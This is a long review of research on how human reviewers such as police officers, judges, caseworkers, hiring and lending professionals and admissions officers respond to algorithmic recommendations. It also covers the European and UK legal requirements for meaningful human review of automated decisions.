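| Fits professional judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Goes against professional judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Selten and colleagues estimated that trust was 0.38 points lower when the advice went against officers' professional judgment, with a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.62, after adjusting for most officers having rated several recommendations. Part of this gap may reflect who was in each group, because officers who saw unexplained advice that fitted their judgment also reported more trust in technology generally. The researchers thought this difference in general trust was too small to matter much.

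They concluded that officers trust AI recommendations only when these confirm what they already thought. The ratings support a milder conclusion, since even advice that went against professional judgment scored above the midpoint of 4. The difference in trust also implies only a small difference in conduct. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds that the officer followed the recommendation, so the 0.38-point difference corresponds to about 10% higher odds. If officers followed 70% of the less trusted recommendations, they would follow about 72% of the more trusted ones. Professional judgment may also affect the choice without changing an officer's trust in the system, so this calculation may not capture its full effect.

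Lower trust in unwelcome advice is not necessarily a bias, either. Suppose a system picks the right one of two places 80% of the time, and an officer working independently picks it 70% of the time. When they agree, the chance that both are right is

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 90%

When they disagree, the chance that the system is right is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

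An officer with no prejudice about machines should therefore trust the system much more when it agrees with them. An officer would be biased if they lowered their trust when it disagrees by more than their own accuracy justifies, or if they rejected advice that is still more likely right than wrong, as it is in this example. The experiment could not test for either kind of bias, because the crimes were fictional and neither place was known to be correct.

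The researchers recorded officers' knowledge of algorithms and general trust in technology, and asked them whether the recommendation matched their professional judgment. But they asked this after the officers had seen the recommendation, which could have influenced the answer. They also excluded a group that had received no recommendation from the analysis. That group could have shown what officers choose without one, and so how much the recommendation changed their decisions.

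Explaining the recommendation made no statistically significant difference to trust. The largest change, from 4.73 to 4.98, was for unwelcome advice, where an explanation would be most useful. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports similarly disappointing results from an experiment in which retired police officers and members of the public used a predictive policing system with explanations in words, pictures or both. Combining words and pictures made the retired officers feel more trust but did not improve their decisions. No form of explanation helped people match their trust to how far the system deserved it.

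### Monitors who miss the largest errors

A reviewer who doubts a system's recommendations is useful only if they doubt the ones that are wrong. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with a task that had correct answers. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how 20 real American high school students had scored in a national mathematics test. The scores were percentile ranks, so a student at 60 had done better than 60% of test takers. Participants saw a short profile of each student and a recommended prediction, and earned more for accurate answers.

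Participants could ask for recommendations from a statistical model or from another person, and they knew that the two were equally accurate on average. In practice, the two recommendations for each student were almost identical. For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became their answer, while the other 184 could change it first.

Participants who could change the recommendations changed 63% of them, but on average they made the predictions slightly worse. Their final answers were off by 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for participants who had to accept the recommendations. They were also less likely to change the worst quarter of recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles from the truth, than the rest (60% compared with 64%). When they did change a recommendation, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles if the error was large and 11.3 if it was small.

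Monitors who recognise bad recommendations should change them more often than others. Out of 100 recommendations, these participants would change 15 of the 25 worst (25 × 0.60) and 48 of the other 75 (75 × 0.64). The worst quarter therefore received 24% of the changes, about the 25% expected if participants had chosen at random. The four-point gap between the two rates is too small to show that monitors change the worst recommendations less often than others, but there is no sign that these participants could identify them.

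The task gave them little chance to do so. They had no information that the model lacked, such as why a particular student might do unexpectedly well, and nobody told them how accurate their earlier predictions had been. A caseworker who has met a client may notice something that the algorithm does not record. The experiment is therefore better evidence against adding a reviewer who has only the system's information than against human review in general.

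Sele and Chugunova found a mild form of automation bias. Participants were equally likely to change recommendations from the model and from a person, but when they made changes, they adjusted the person's recommendations by 0.9 percentiles more than the model's. They also preferred the model, choosing it 66% of the time when they had to accept its predictions and about 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust them. Being able to adjust the predictions also made participants more confident in the results but did not improve them.

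Participants rated algorithms favourably on average (67 on a scale from 0 to 100) but were more divided about using them for important decisions that affect people (50). The researchers used these answers to describe the group, not to explain who intervened. Participants' choice of a source for their recommendations gave another measure of preference. In 40% of cases, those who could intervene received recommendations from the source they had not chosen. Their adjustments were about as large and as accurate as those of people who got their choice, so preferring an algorithm did not make people noticeably better or worse at monitoring it.

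When people see the recommendation may matter more. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the recommendation was already filled in, so participants started from the model's number instead of forming their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments in which people judged criminal defendants and received advice from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own judgment. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when it came first. An agency could therefore ask reviewers to record a view before showing them the recommendation, though this takes longer and may also make them less willing to accept correct advice.

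### Hiring and lending with a biased system

The experiment that measured reviewers' own leanings most directly came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 decisions, choosing each time between two applicants for a job or a loan.

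The applicants were real people. Those in the hiring experiment had earlier added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Those in the lending experiment had earlier received money, which tripled in value, and decided how much to return. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. They earned more if the applicant they hired was better at sums or the one they lent to returned more.

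Beforehand, the researchers asked the professionals which of these characteristics mattered to them and what type of applicant they preferred. They then randomly assigned each professional to decide alone, with a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" one that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

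The warning made no detectable difference. Professionals gave the generic system's grades as much weight as the fair system's. The table shows how the two systems changed their choices between otherwise similar applicants.

| How professionals decided | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| With the fair system | No clear preference | Favoured Germans |
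| With the generic system | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Human review therefore did not stop the generic system from introducing discrimination against women, and the fair system removed one bias but not the other. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team responsible for the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. But the professionals slightly favoured women when they decided on their own, and this offset part of the generic system's bias.

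The professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, which suggests that distrust of algorithms cost them money. However, the gain from following the advice may be inflated, because the researchers had trained the systems on results from the same group of applicants. A real employer has to judge people whose performance nobody has yet observed.

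Professionals also tended to choose the types of applicant they had said they preferred. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences and followed the generic system more often when it matched those preferences, which resembles selective adherence. Selective adherence is not needed to explain the results, however, because professionals' preferences influenced their choices equally with the fair system, the generic system and no system.

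Suppose a manager who prefers younger applicants picks the younger of two people 60% of the time when deciding alone. Advice in favour of the younger one raises this to 70%, and advice in favour of the older one lowers it to 50%. The manager then follows welcome advice 70% of the time and unwelcome advice 50% of the time, although both kinds shift the decision by ten percentage points. The difference comes from the manager's existing preference, not from greater receptiveness to welcome advice.

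Selective adherence in the stricter sense would mean that welcome advice moves decisions further than unwelcome advice does. Gaudeul and colleagues could test for this because they had a comparison group of 460 professionals who decided without advice. They found that advice had the same influence whether or not it was welcome, which suggests that a system adds its bias to the reviewer's instead of replacing or strengthening it. It also means that a fair system gives no protection against a reviewer who wants to discriminate.

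In the experiments with and without algorithms, the views people brought to a case affected both the decisions they made alone and the advice they accepted. The judges responded to a defendant's character, which they were legally required to ignore, and the hiring and lending professionals kept to their preferences when a system's advice conflicted with them. But only the hiring and lending professionals had stated their preferences beforehand, and they had done so shortly before deciding, with a table on screen summarising their answers. This reminder may have encouraged them to choose consistently with those answers.

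In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. The online task had largely left out this influence, so reviewers who work inside an organisation may act less on their own preferences, and more on the organisation's, than the experiment suggests. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

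## Officials who work with algorithmic recommendations

Outside the laboratory, several agencies have given officials algorithmic advice while leaving the final decision to them, and researchers have compared the advice with what the officials did. Researchers can measure fairly easily how often officials override the advice, but it is much harder to find out whether they are right to, because the agency seldom learns what would have happened if they had followed it.

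### Swiss caseworkers and the predictions they did not open

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a system called Statistically Assisted Programme Selection, which the Swiss government tested in 21 employment offices in 2005. For each jobseeker, the system estimated how many of the next 12 months the person would spend in stable employment (a job lasting at least three months) if they started a given type of programme now or took none. In one example, the estimates were 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job-search course. The screen showed the statistically best options, here no programme and the computer course, in green.

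The researchers excluded caseworkers who had said they were unwilling to take part, then randomly gave about half of the rest access to the predictions. Caseworkers with access had 18,713 jobseekers, and those without had 16,677. Those with access received an hour's introduction and remained free to choose any programme. The researchers also calculated predictions for the jobseekers of caseworkers without access but kept these hidden, to see how often caseworkers would choose the recommended programme without seeing the recommendation.

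Access to the predictions made no difference to how often caseworkers chose the recommended options. Within 90 days, caseworkers in both groups had given 12% of jobseekers the top recommendation and 29% one of the statistically best options. These figures exclude two offices in Geneva, where caseworkers hardly ever looked at the predictions. Random choices among six to nine options would have matched the top recommendation 11–17% of the time, so the caseworkers were not already favouring the system's top recommendation.

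Caseworkers opened the predictions for only 37% of the jobseekers they could have looked up, and 21 caseworkers never opened any. But this low use does not fully explain the result. If opening a prediction had raised the chance of a match from 12% to 22%, the average for the whole group would have risen to nearly 16% (12 + 0.37 × 10). Behncke and colleagues found no clear effect of opening a prediction either.

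They suggest that caseworkers trusted their own judgment more than the system, or feared that it would later limit their freedom. The trial did not measure these attitudes, but a separate survey they cite suggests another explanation. Around 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled jobseekers was to improve the client's personal situation, while 35% named lasting employment and 25% a rapid return to work. Swiss law puts most weight on a rapid return and none on the client's personal situation. A caseworker who sends someone on a course to restore their confidence has little use for even an accurate forecast of months in work.

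The advice changed so few choices that the trial cannot show whether the caseworkers were wrong to ignore it. They may have been, since earlier Swiss research found that caseworkers chose programmes no better than random allocation would have.

### Risk scores at sentencing in Virginia

Judges in Virginia responded to algorithmic advice, but selectively. In the early 2000s, courts there began using a score for the risk of reoffending, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative to incarceration. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Defendants so close to the cut-off were otherwise much alike,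 so the recommendation must have influenced the judges. Still, judges followed it for fewer than half of the defendants who qualified.

Judges tended to depart from the advice in favor of young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, but it rose by 4.

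The scores did not reduce the overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety. The judges' leniency toward the young was a mistake if preventing crime is the only purpose of a sentence, but it was reasonable if a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same offence, which the score was never designed to assess. Researchers therefore need to settle what a decision is for before they can say whether an override was good.

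### Effort, blame and supervision

Some of the difference between the Swiss caseworkers and the American judges may come from the effort needed to see the algorithm's output. The caseworkers had to log in to a separate web application to see a prediction. Bail judges in one American city find the recommendation in the same report as the charges and the defendant's record, and they usually base their decisions on that report.

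Officials may also follow advice because it protects them from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even when the predictions of risk did not, so the recommendations had an effect beyond the information they gave about the defendant. Albright suggests that mistakes had less serious consequences for judges who followed the recommendations, because they could point to the advice if a defendant committed a crime after release.

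Virginia's risk assessment tool for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences for these offenders became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suspected that low scores gave judges cover to be lenient. Many judges told the researchers that judges suffer more for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

Elections can instead lead judges to follow an algorithm's advice more often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct before trial changed little. The judges' trust in the algorithm is unlikely to have risen and fallen so quickly, so they probably followed its advice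 to avoid criticism. Swiss caseworkers had less reason to protect themselves this way, because the public rarely hears about a badly chosen computer course.

Supervisors can also stop officers from acting on their disagreement with a recommendation. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes officers who used a risk tool when deciding whether to detain or release people. After the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, officers were only slightly more likely to override its advice to detain, and supervisors overruled more of their decisions to release. An officer who thought the new recommendations too harsh had little chance of acting on that view.

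Behncke and colleagues recommend giving caseworkers incentives to comply, at least during a trial, so that researchers can find out whether the advice works. That is sensible for a trial, but rewarding compliance gives officials a reason to follow bad advice. These settings also differed in effort, blame and supervision, so comparing them cannot show which matters most.

### How to tell whether an override was right

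Bail is well suited to testing the quality of overrides because the law gives judges a narrow goal. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. These judges must release most defendants while minimising misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends). They may not use bail to punish, and may consider a defendant's circumstances only as evidence of risk.

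The pretrial agency gives the judge a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crime. The algorithm recommends detention only for defendants with the highest score for new crime, about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

Simply counting how many defendants went on to commit misconduct would be unfair to lenient judges. A judge might agree with the algorithm about who is riskiest but want to release more people than its designers did, and releasing riskier people would normally raise the misconduct rate. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

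Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

M(judge) is the share of the judge's released defendants who commit misconduct. M(algorithm) is what that share would be if the algorithm released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. Δ is M(judge) minus M(algorithm), so a positive Δ means that the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate. For example, if a judge releases 84.5% of defendants, 16% of those released commit misconduct, and the researchers estimate that the share would be 13.8% under the algorithm, then Δ is +2.2 percentage points.

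Calculating M(algorithm) is difficult because the algorithm would release some people whom judges detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Suppose 100 defendants have low scores. Judges release 90 of them, and 12 commit misconduct, a rate of 13.3%. If 4 of the 10 detained defendants would also have committed misconduct, the true rate for the group is 16%. A researcher who looked only at the released defendants would make the algorithm seem better than it is.

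Angelova and colleagues filled this gap by comparing lenient and strict judges. The judges work in rotating shifts, so defendants are assigned to them largely by chance, and all the judges see similar defendants. Suppose three judges release 80%, 90% and 95% of the defendants with low scores, and see misconduct rates of 12%, 13% and 13.5% among those they release. The misconduct rate rises by one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the release rate. A judge who released everyone should therefore see a rate of about 14%, which is the estimate for the whole low-score group, including the people other judges detained. The researchers repeated this for a series of score cut-offs, which gave them the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

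### The judges who did better than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges had higher misconduct rates among the defendants they released than the algorithm would have had, while the other 10%, about six judges, had lower rates. They also estimated that 69% of judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random, and that overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. The published article gives the same 90% and 10%.

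These shares have wide margins of error. The 90% has a standard error of 6 points, so the share of judges who did better could plausibly be zero or more than 20%. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points.

The results also depend heavily on the estimate of how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Without any assumption about that behavior, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0 to 98%. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. Judges actually released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, so the estimate implies that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have done so ((14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) / 0.17).

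This is surprising, because judges detained a much larger share of the defendants with the highest scores, and these defendants committed misconduct more often when released. Either the judges chose very badly among people with the same score, or the method understates how risky the detained defendants were. Some evidence favours the first explanation. When the researchers estimated misconduct only up to the release rate of the most lenient judge, and considered the best and worst cases for the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

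Luck alone does not explain the differences between judges. When the researchers predicted from the first half of a judge's cases that the judge would do one point worse than the algorithm, the judge did about 0.7 points worse in the second half. To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues classed judges as "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the algorithm, and all others as "high-skill". The high-skill group could therefore include a judge with an 80% probability of having done worse. On average, though, that group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

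The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the information in its scores in much the same way. They did not differ in experience, sex, race or political party. Former police officers were 25 points less likely to be high-skill, but the researchers tested several characteristics, so one result of that strength could easily arise by chance.

The high-skill judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. The table shows how they differed from the low-skill judges, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The last three rows come from a survey of 28 of the judges, who rated how important 19 factors were in deciding whether to demand bail money.

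| What the researchers compared | High-skill minus low-skill judges |
|---|---|
| Demanded bail money | −9.9 (5.0) |
| Ordered supervision before trial | +12.8 (5.8) |
| Set drug or alcohol conditions, such as treatment | +9.3 (3.2) |
| Survey: gave high weight to facts the algorithm uses | +3.4 (11.8) |
| Survey: gave high weight to race, gender and similar traits | −19.0 (9.8) |
| Survey: gave high weight to mental health, substance abuse, finances and similar facts | +16.4 (8.1) |

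Low-skill judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. Judges sometimes handled the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. Yet over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the fall was concentrated among non-white defendants, whose release rate dropped by 10 points.

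The survey is the closest available evidence on how officials' views relate to the quality of their overrides. It suggests that judges do better when they ask whether a defendant is ill, addicted or unable to pay, and worse when they give weight to race. This is plausible, since a judge who knows that a defendant cannot afford bail also knows that demanding it amounts to detention. But the sample of 28 judges is very small, and both differences are only about twice their standard errors. The judges were also describing how they set bail money, not how they decide when to reject the algorithm's advice.

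These answers show what judges considered relevant, but nobody asked them whether they trusted the scores or felt bound by the recommendations. Still, if the groups differed mainly in how much they trusted the algorithm, the high-skill judges should have overridden it less often, and there was no clear sign that they did.

High-skill judges may also have succeeded because they ordered more supervision and more drug and alcohol conditions. The method assumes that a defendant's risk is the same whichever judge decides the case, but if these measures prevent misconduct, part of the judges' advantage came from helping people after release rather than from choosing better whom to release. A court could then keep that part of the benefit by letting the algorithm decide on release and judges set the conditions.

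### Screeners who corrected a child welfare score

The evidence from child welfare is more favourable to human review. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, summarise two studies of workers who decide which reports to child welfare hotlines to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the algorithm when it showed them a wrong estimate of the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The participants in Sele and Chugunova's laboratory task could not pick out the worst recommendations, but they had no information beyond what the model used, whereas a screener also knows what the caller reported.

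Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. If the algorithm had decided alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation would have been 20%. The screeners' decisions reduced it to 9%. This does not prove that their decisions were better, because a narrower gap does not show whether they found the children who were in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues' result is stronger evidence of good judgment because it concerns scores known to be wrong.

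Officials' discretion can also widen racial gaps. Lee and colleagues cite a paper by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommended default and set harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues also ran an experiment at a highly selective American university during the 2022 admissions season. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on how likely the university would have been to admit similar applicants in the past. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate, one trained on a single year of applications and the other on two. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the officers saw.

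The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, with an average gap of about two points. If officers relied heavily on the score, an applicant's chance of admission would depend on which model supplied it. Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. Lee and colleagues found little evidence that the choice of score influenced decisions.

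The experiment rules out a large absolute effect, but not a large effect relative to the university's low admission rate. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score. An increase of 0.42 percentage points would improve an applicant's chances by about a tenth, and the largest plausible effect, about 1.1 points, would improve them by more than a quarter. However, the researchers found no sign of an effect among applicants with a score of 9 or 10 from at least one model, the group in which officers had the most places to give.

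Even if the true effect is zero, the officers may have ignored the score, like the Swiss caseworkers, or taken it seriously but treated a difference of a point or two as unimportant. Lee and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no group of applications without scores. The university had told officers to use the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, not as advice on whom to admit, so officers elsewhere might respond more strongly to an explicit recommendation.

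### Saving overrides for the cases that need them

An official who rarely overrides a system may simply be saving overrides for later. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who can depart from the standard recommendation only a limited number of times, because places are scarce or managers object to frequent exceptions. In each period the caseworker sees how much good an override would do and must decide whether to use one now. Let V(t, k) be the total benefit the caseworker can expect with t periods and k overrides left. The best rule is to override when the gain is at least

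V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1)

which is what the caseworker would lose later by having one override fewer.

When a caseworker has two days and one override left, this threshold is the average gain from an override tomorrow. Suppose gains are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The average is 5, so the caseworker should override today in half of all cases. Now suppose an override gains 2 in 95% of cases and 62 in the remaining 5%, for instance by preventing serious harm to a family. The average is still 5, but the caseworker should override today in only 5% of cases. Multiplying every gain by ten would change neither answer. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, in general, the best rate of overriding depends on how unevenly the gains are distributed, not on how large they are.

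The researchers compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. The caseworkers had no algorithm to follow, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree to predict their placements and counted each departure from its prediction as an override. These overrides are therefore unusual placements, and some may only reflect errors in the tree.

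Caseworkers' use of discretion varied with the number of free places. When 4.4 more households (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers had 19% lower odds of sending a household to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing. The odds of an override of either kind were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Caseworkers may have used up their discretion early in the week, as the model predicts under some conditions, or households who had waited over the weekend may have had more unusual needs.

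An override rate is no better a measure of officials' attitudes than a sanction rate, because two caseworkers with the same opinion of a system will override it at different rates if only one of them has empty beds to offer.

### Choosing who may override

Human reviewers in these agencies sometimes departed from the system's recommendations, but their changes did not reliably improve on them. Judges in the same city, with the same reports, differed greatly in the quality of their overrides, so one option would be to let only the better judges depart from the algorithm. The bail results can be used to estimate roughly how much this would help.

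The high-skill judges did 1.5 percentage points better than the algorithm, the low-skill judges did 3.5 points worse, and the average was 2.4 points worse. These figures imply that high-skill judges handled about 22% of cases. If every judge had followed the algorithm's ranking while releasing the same share of defendants, the misconduct rate would have fallen by 2.4 points. If only the low-skill judges had done so, it would have fallen by about 2.7 points (0.78 × 3.5). Letting the high-skill judges keep their discretion would therefore lower the rate by about a further 0.3 points, or three cases of misconduct for every 1,000 defendants released.

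That gain depends on identifying the better judges. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and released about 500 defendants, so chance alone gives a judge's misconduct rate a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points (√(0.159 × 0.841 / 506)). A judge who is truly 1.5 points better than the algorithm would appear worse about one time in six. With 100 cases, the same judge would appear worse more than one time in three.

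## Human review and sign-off for AI systems

Many laws require a person to review what an automated system recommends, and AI developers rely on people to approve an agent's actions or a model's release. These arrangements work only if the person can recognise a mistake, is free to act on it and cares enough to do so. Judges in one city who had the same reports and powers differed greatly in how well they overrode an algorithm, so appointing a reviewer does not guarantee a good review.

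### What the law requires of a reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Because the article covers only decisions made without a person, regulators have had to define how much a person must do. Privacy regulators' guidance, which the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) quotes, requires anyone who reviews a contested decision to have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". In 2019 the ICO applied a similar test to people involved in a decision from the start, saying they should not routinely apply the system's recommendation.

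The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated a probability and left the decision to the bank. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An employee's signature on the refusal therefore does not take the score outside Article 22 if the score determines the decision in practice. Checking whether it does requires comparing the scores with employees' decisions, which the ruling did not oblige lenders to do. Breaches can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects an €825 million fine for Uber with Article 22.

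Under provisions now in force, the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may still make many such decisions, but must tell people about them and let them comment, contest the result and have a person review it.

The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains what makes human review "meaningful". The reviewer should examine the decision while it can still change, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind the decision. Every decision needs this review, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

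The consultation on this draft closed in May 2026, but *AdTech 3.0*, published by the ICO on 13 November 2026, still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, a code of practice that courts must take into account is not expected to take effect until 2027.

The American privacy group EPIC objected that limiting guidance to decisions without meaningful human involvement leaves a loophole for people who act solely on the system's conclusion. The ICO's criteria would class such a person as a rubber stamp, which formally closes the loophole, but someone still has to notice that the person is not really reviewing the decision.

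Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. These people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

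Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities.

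| Rule | What the reviewer must have | What the organisation must record or monitor |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with regulators' guidance | Authority and capability to change the decision | No specific duty concerning reviewers |
| UK test, with draft guidance | Training, discretion, authority and the relevant data, in every case | How a person was involved in the decision |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority, support and the means to stay aware of automation bias | The system's operation, with its automatic logs kept for at least six months |

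None of these rules requires an organisation to measure how well its reviewers decide or how much their decisions differ. The monitoring duty in Article 26 comes close, but it concerns faults in the AI system. An organisation could comply by training ten reviewers and giving them authority, and never find out that one of them approves everything.

The ICO's advice goes further than the law. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the regulator's early concern with reviewers who merely rubber-stamp a system's output. In its audit toolkit *Human review*, the ICO now expects organisations to log each override with the reasons, give reviewers manageable caseloads and have a way to revisit decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer". It also suggests, as an option, "mystery shopping", in which organisations deliberately give reviewers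 misleading information. The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends analysing how often reviewers change contested decisions. It treats frequent changes as a possible sign of a faulty system, though they could equally come from an unusually sympathetic reviewer.

### Reviewers who could disagree but seldom do

A reviewer can have all the authority the law requires and still not review much. The ICO, a UK regulator, examined how employers used recruitment tools that score each applicant, and concluded in *Meaningful human involvement* that many decisions were in practice solely automated. Most employers had believed that the tools only supported their managers' decisions, because managers looked at the scores and chose whom to interview. In one case study, a manager trained to review every applicant concentrated on those marked green and only glanced at those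 marked red before rejecting them, so only some applicants got a real review.

Workload explains much of this, whatever managers' attitudes. Suppose a tool marks 250 of 400 applicants red. Spending five minutes on each of the 250 would take almost 21 hours, and most of that time would go to confirming rejections. A manager who trusts the tool will stop looking sooner than one who doubts it, but both have to stop at some point. The ICO's findings do not show how managers' opinions affected where they stopped.

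An organisation can also make it harder for staff to disagree with a tool than to agree with it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Dutch city's public register of algorithms, examines Avola, a tool that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility to an applicant's data. The city emphasises in the register that caseworkers make the final decision, but a legal adviser from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions under which they do so. De Troya and colleagues describe caseworkers who may be short of time and who, if they depart from the tool, have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check.

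A simple model shows what such a duty could do. Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a probability *p* that the tool is wrong, and considers wrongly accepting its answer exactly as bad as wrongly rejecting it. If disagreeing takes no extra effort, the caseworker should override whenever *p* is above 50%. Now let *c* be the burden of writing the justification, measured as a fraction of the harm of a wrong decision. The caseworker will override only if

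p > (1 + c) / 2

With *c* at 0.4, the caseworker has to be 70% sure that the tool is wrong before overriding it. Two caseworkers with the same doubts will also act differently if one of them minds paperwork or supervision more. Requiring a short justification in a random sample of all cases, including those where the caseworker agreed with the tool, would make the burden more even between agreeing and overriding.

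Having to justify overrides may also deter arbitrary or discriminatory ones, and it creates a record of why people disagree with the tool. The study cannot show which effect is larger, because its eight participants worked in city administration, ombudsmen's offices and civil society organisations, and none was a caseworker. It found that the city did not track the tool's errors. According to an official assessment, errors were so marginal "that no number can be attached to it". Without a count of errors, nobody can tell whether caseworkers override too seldom.

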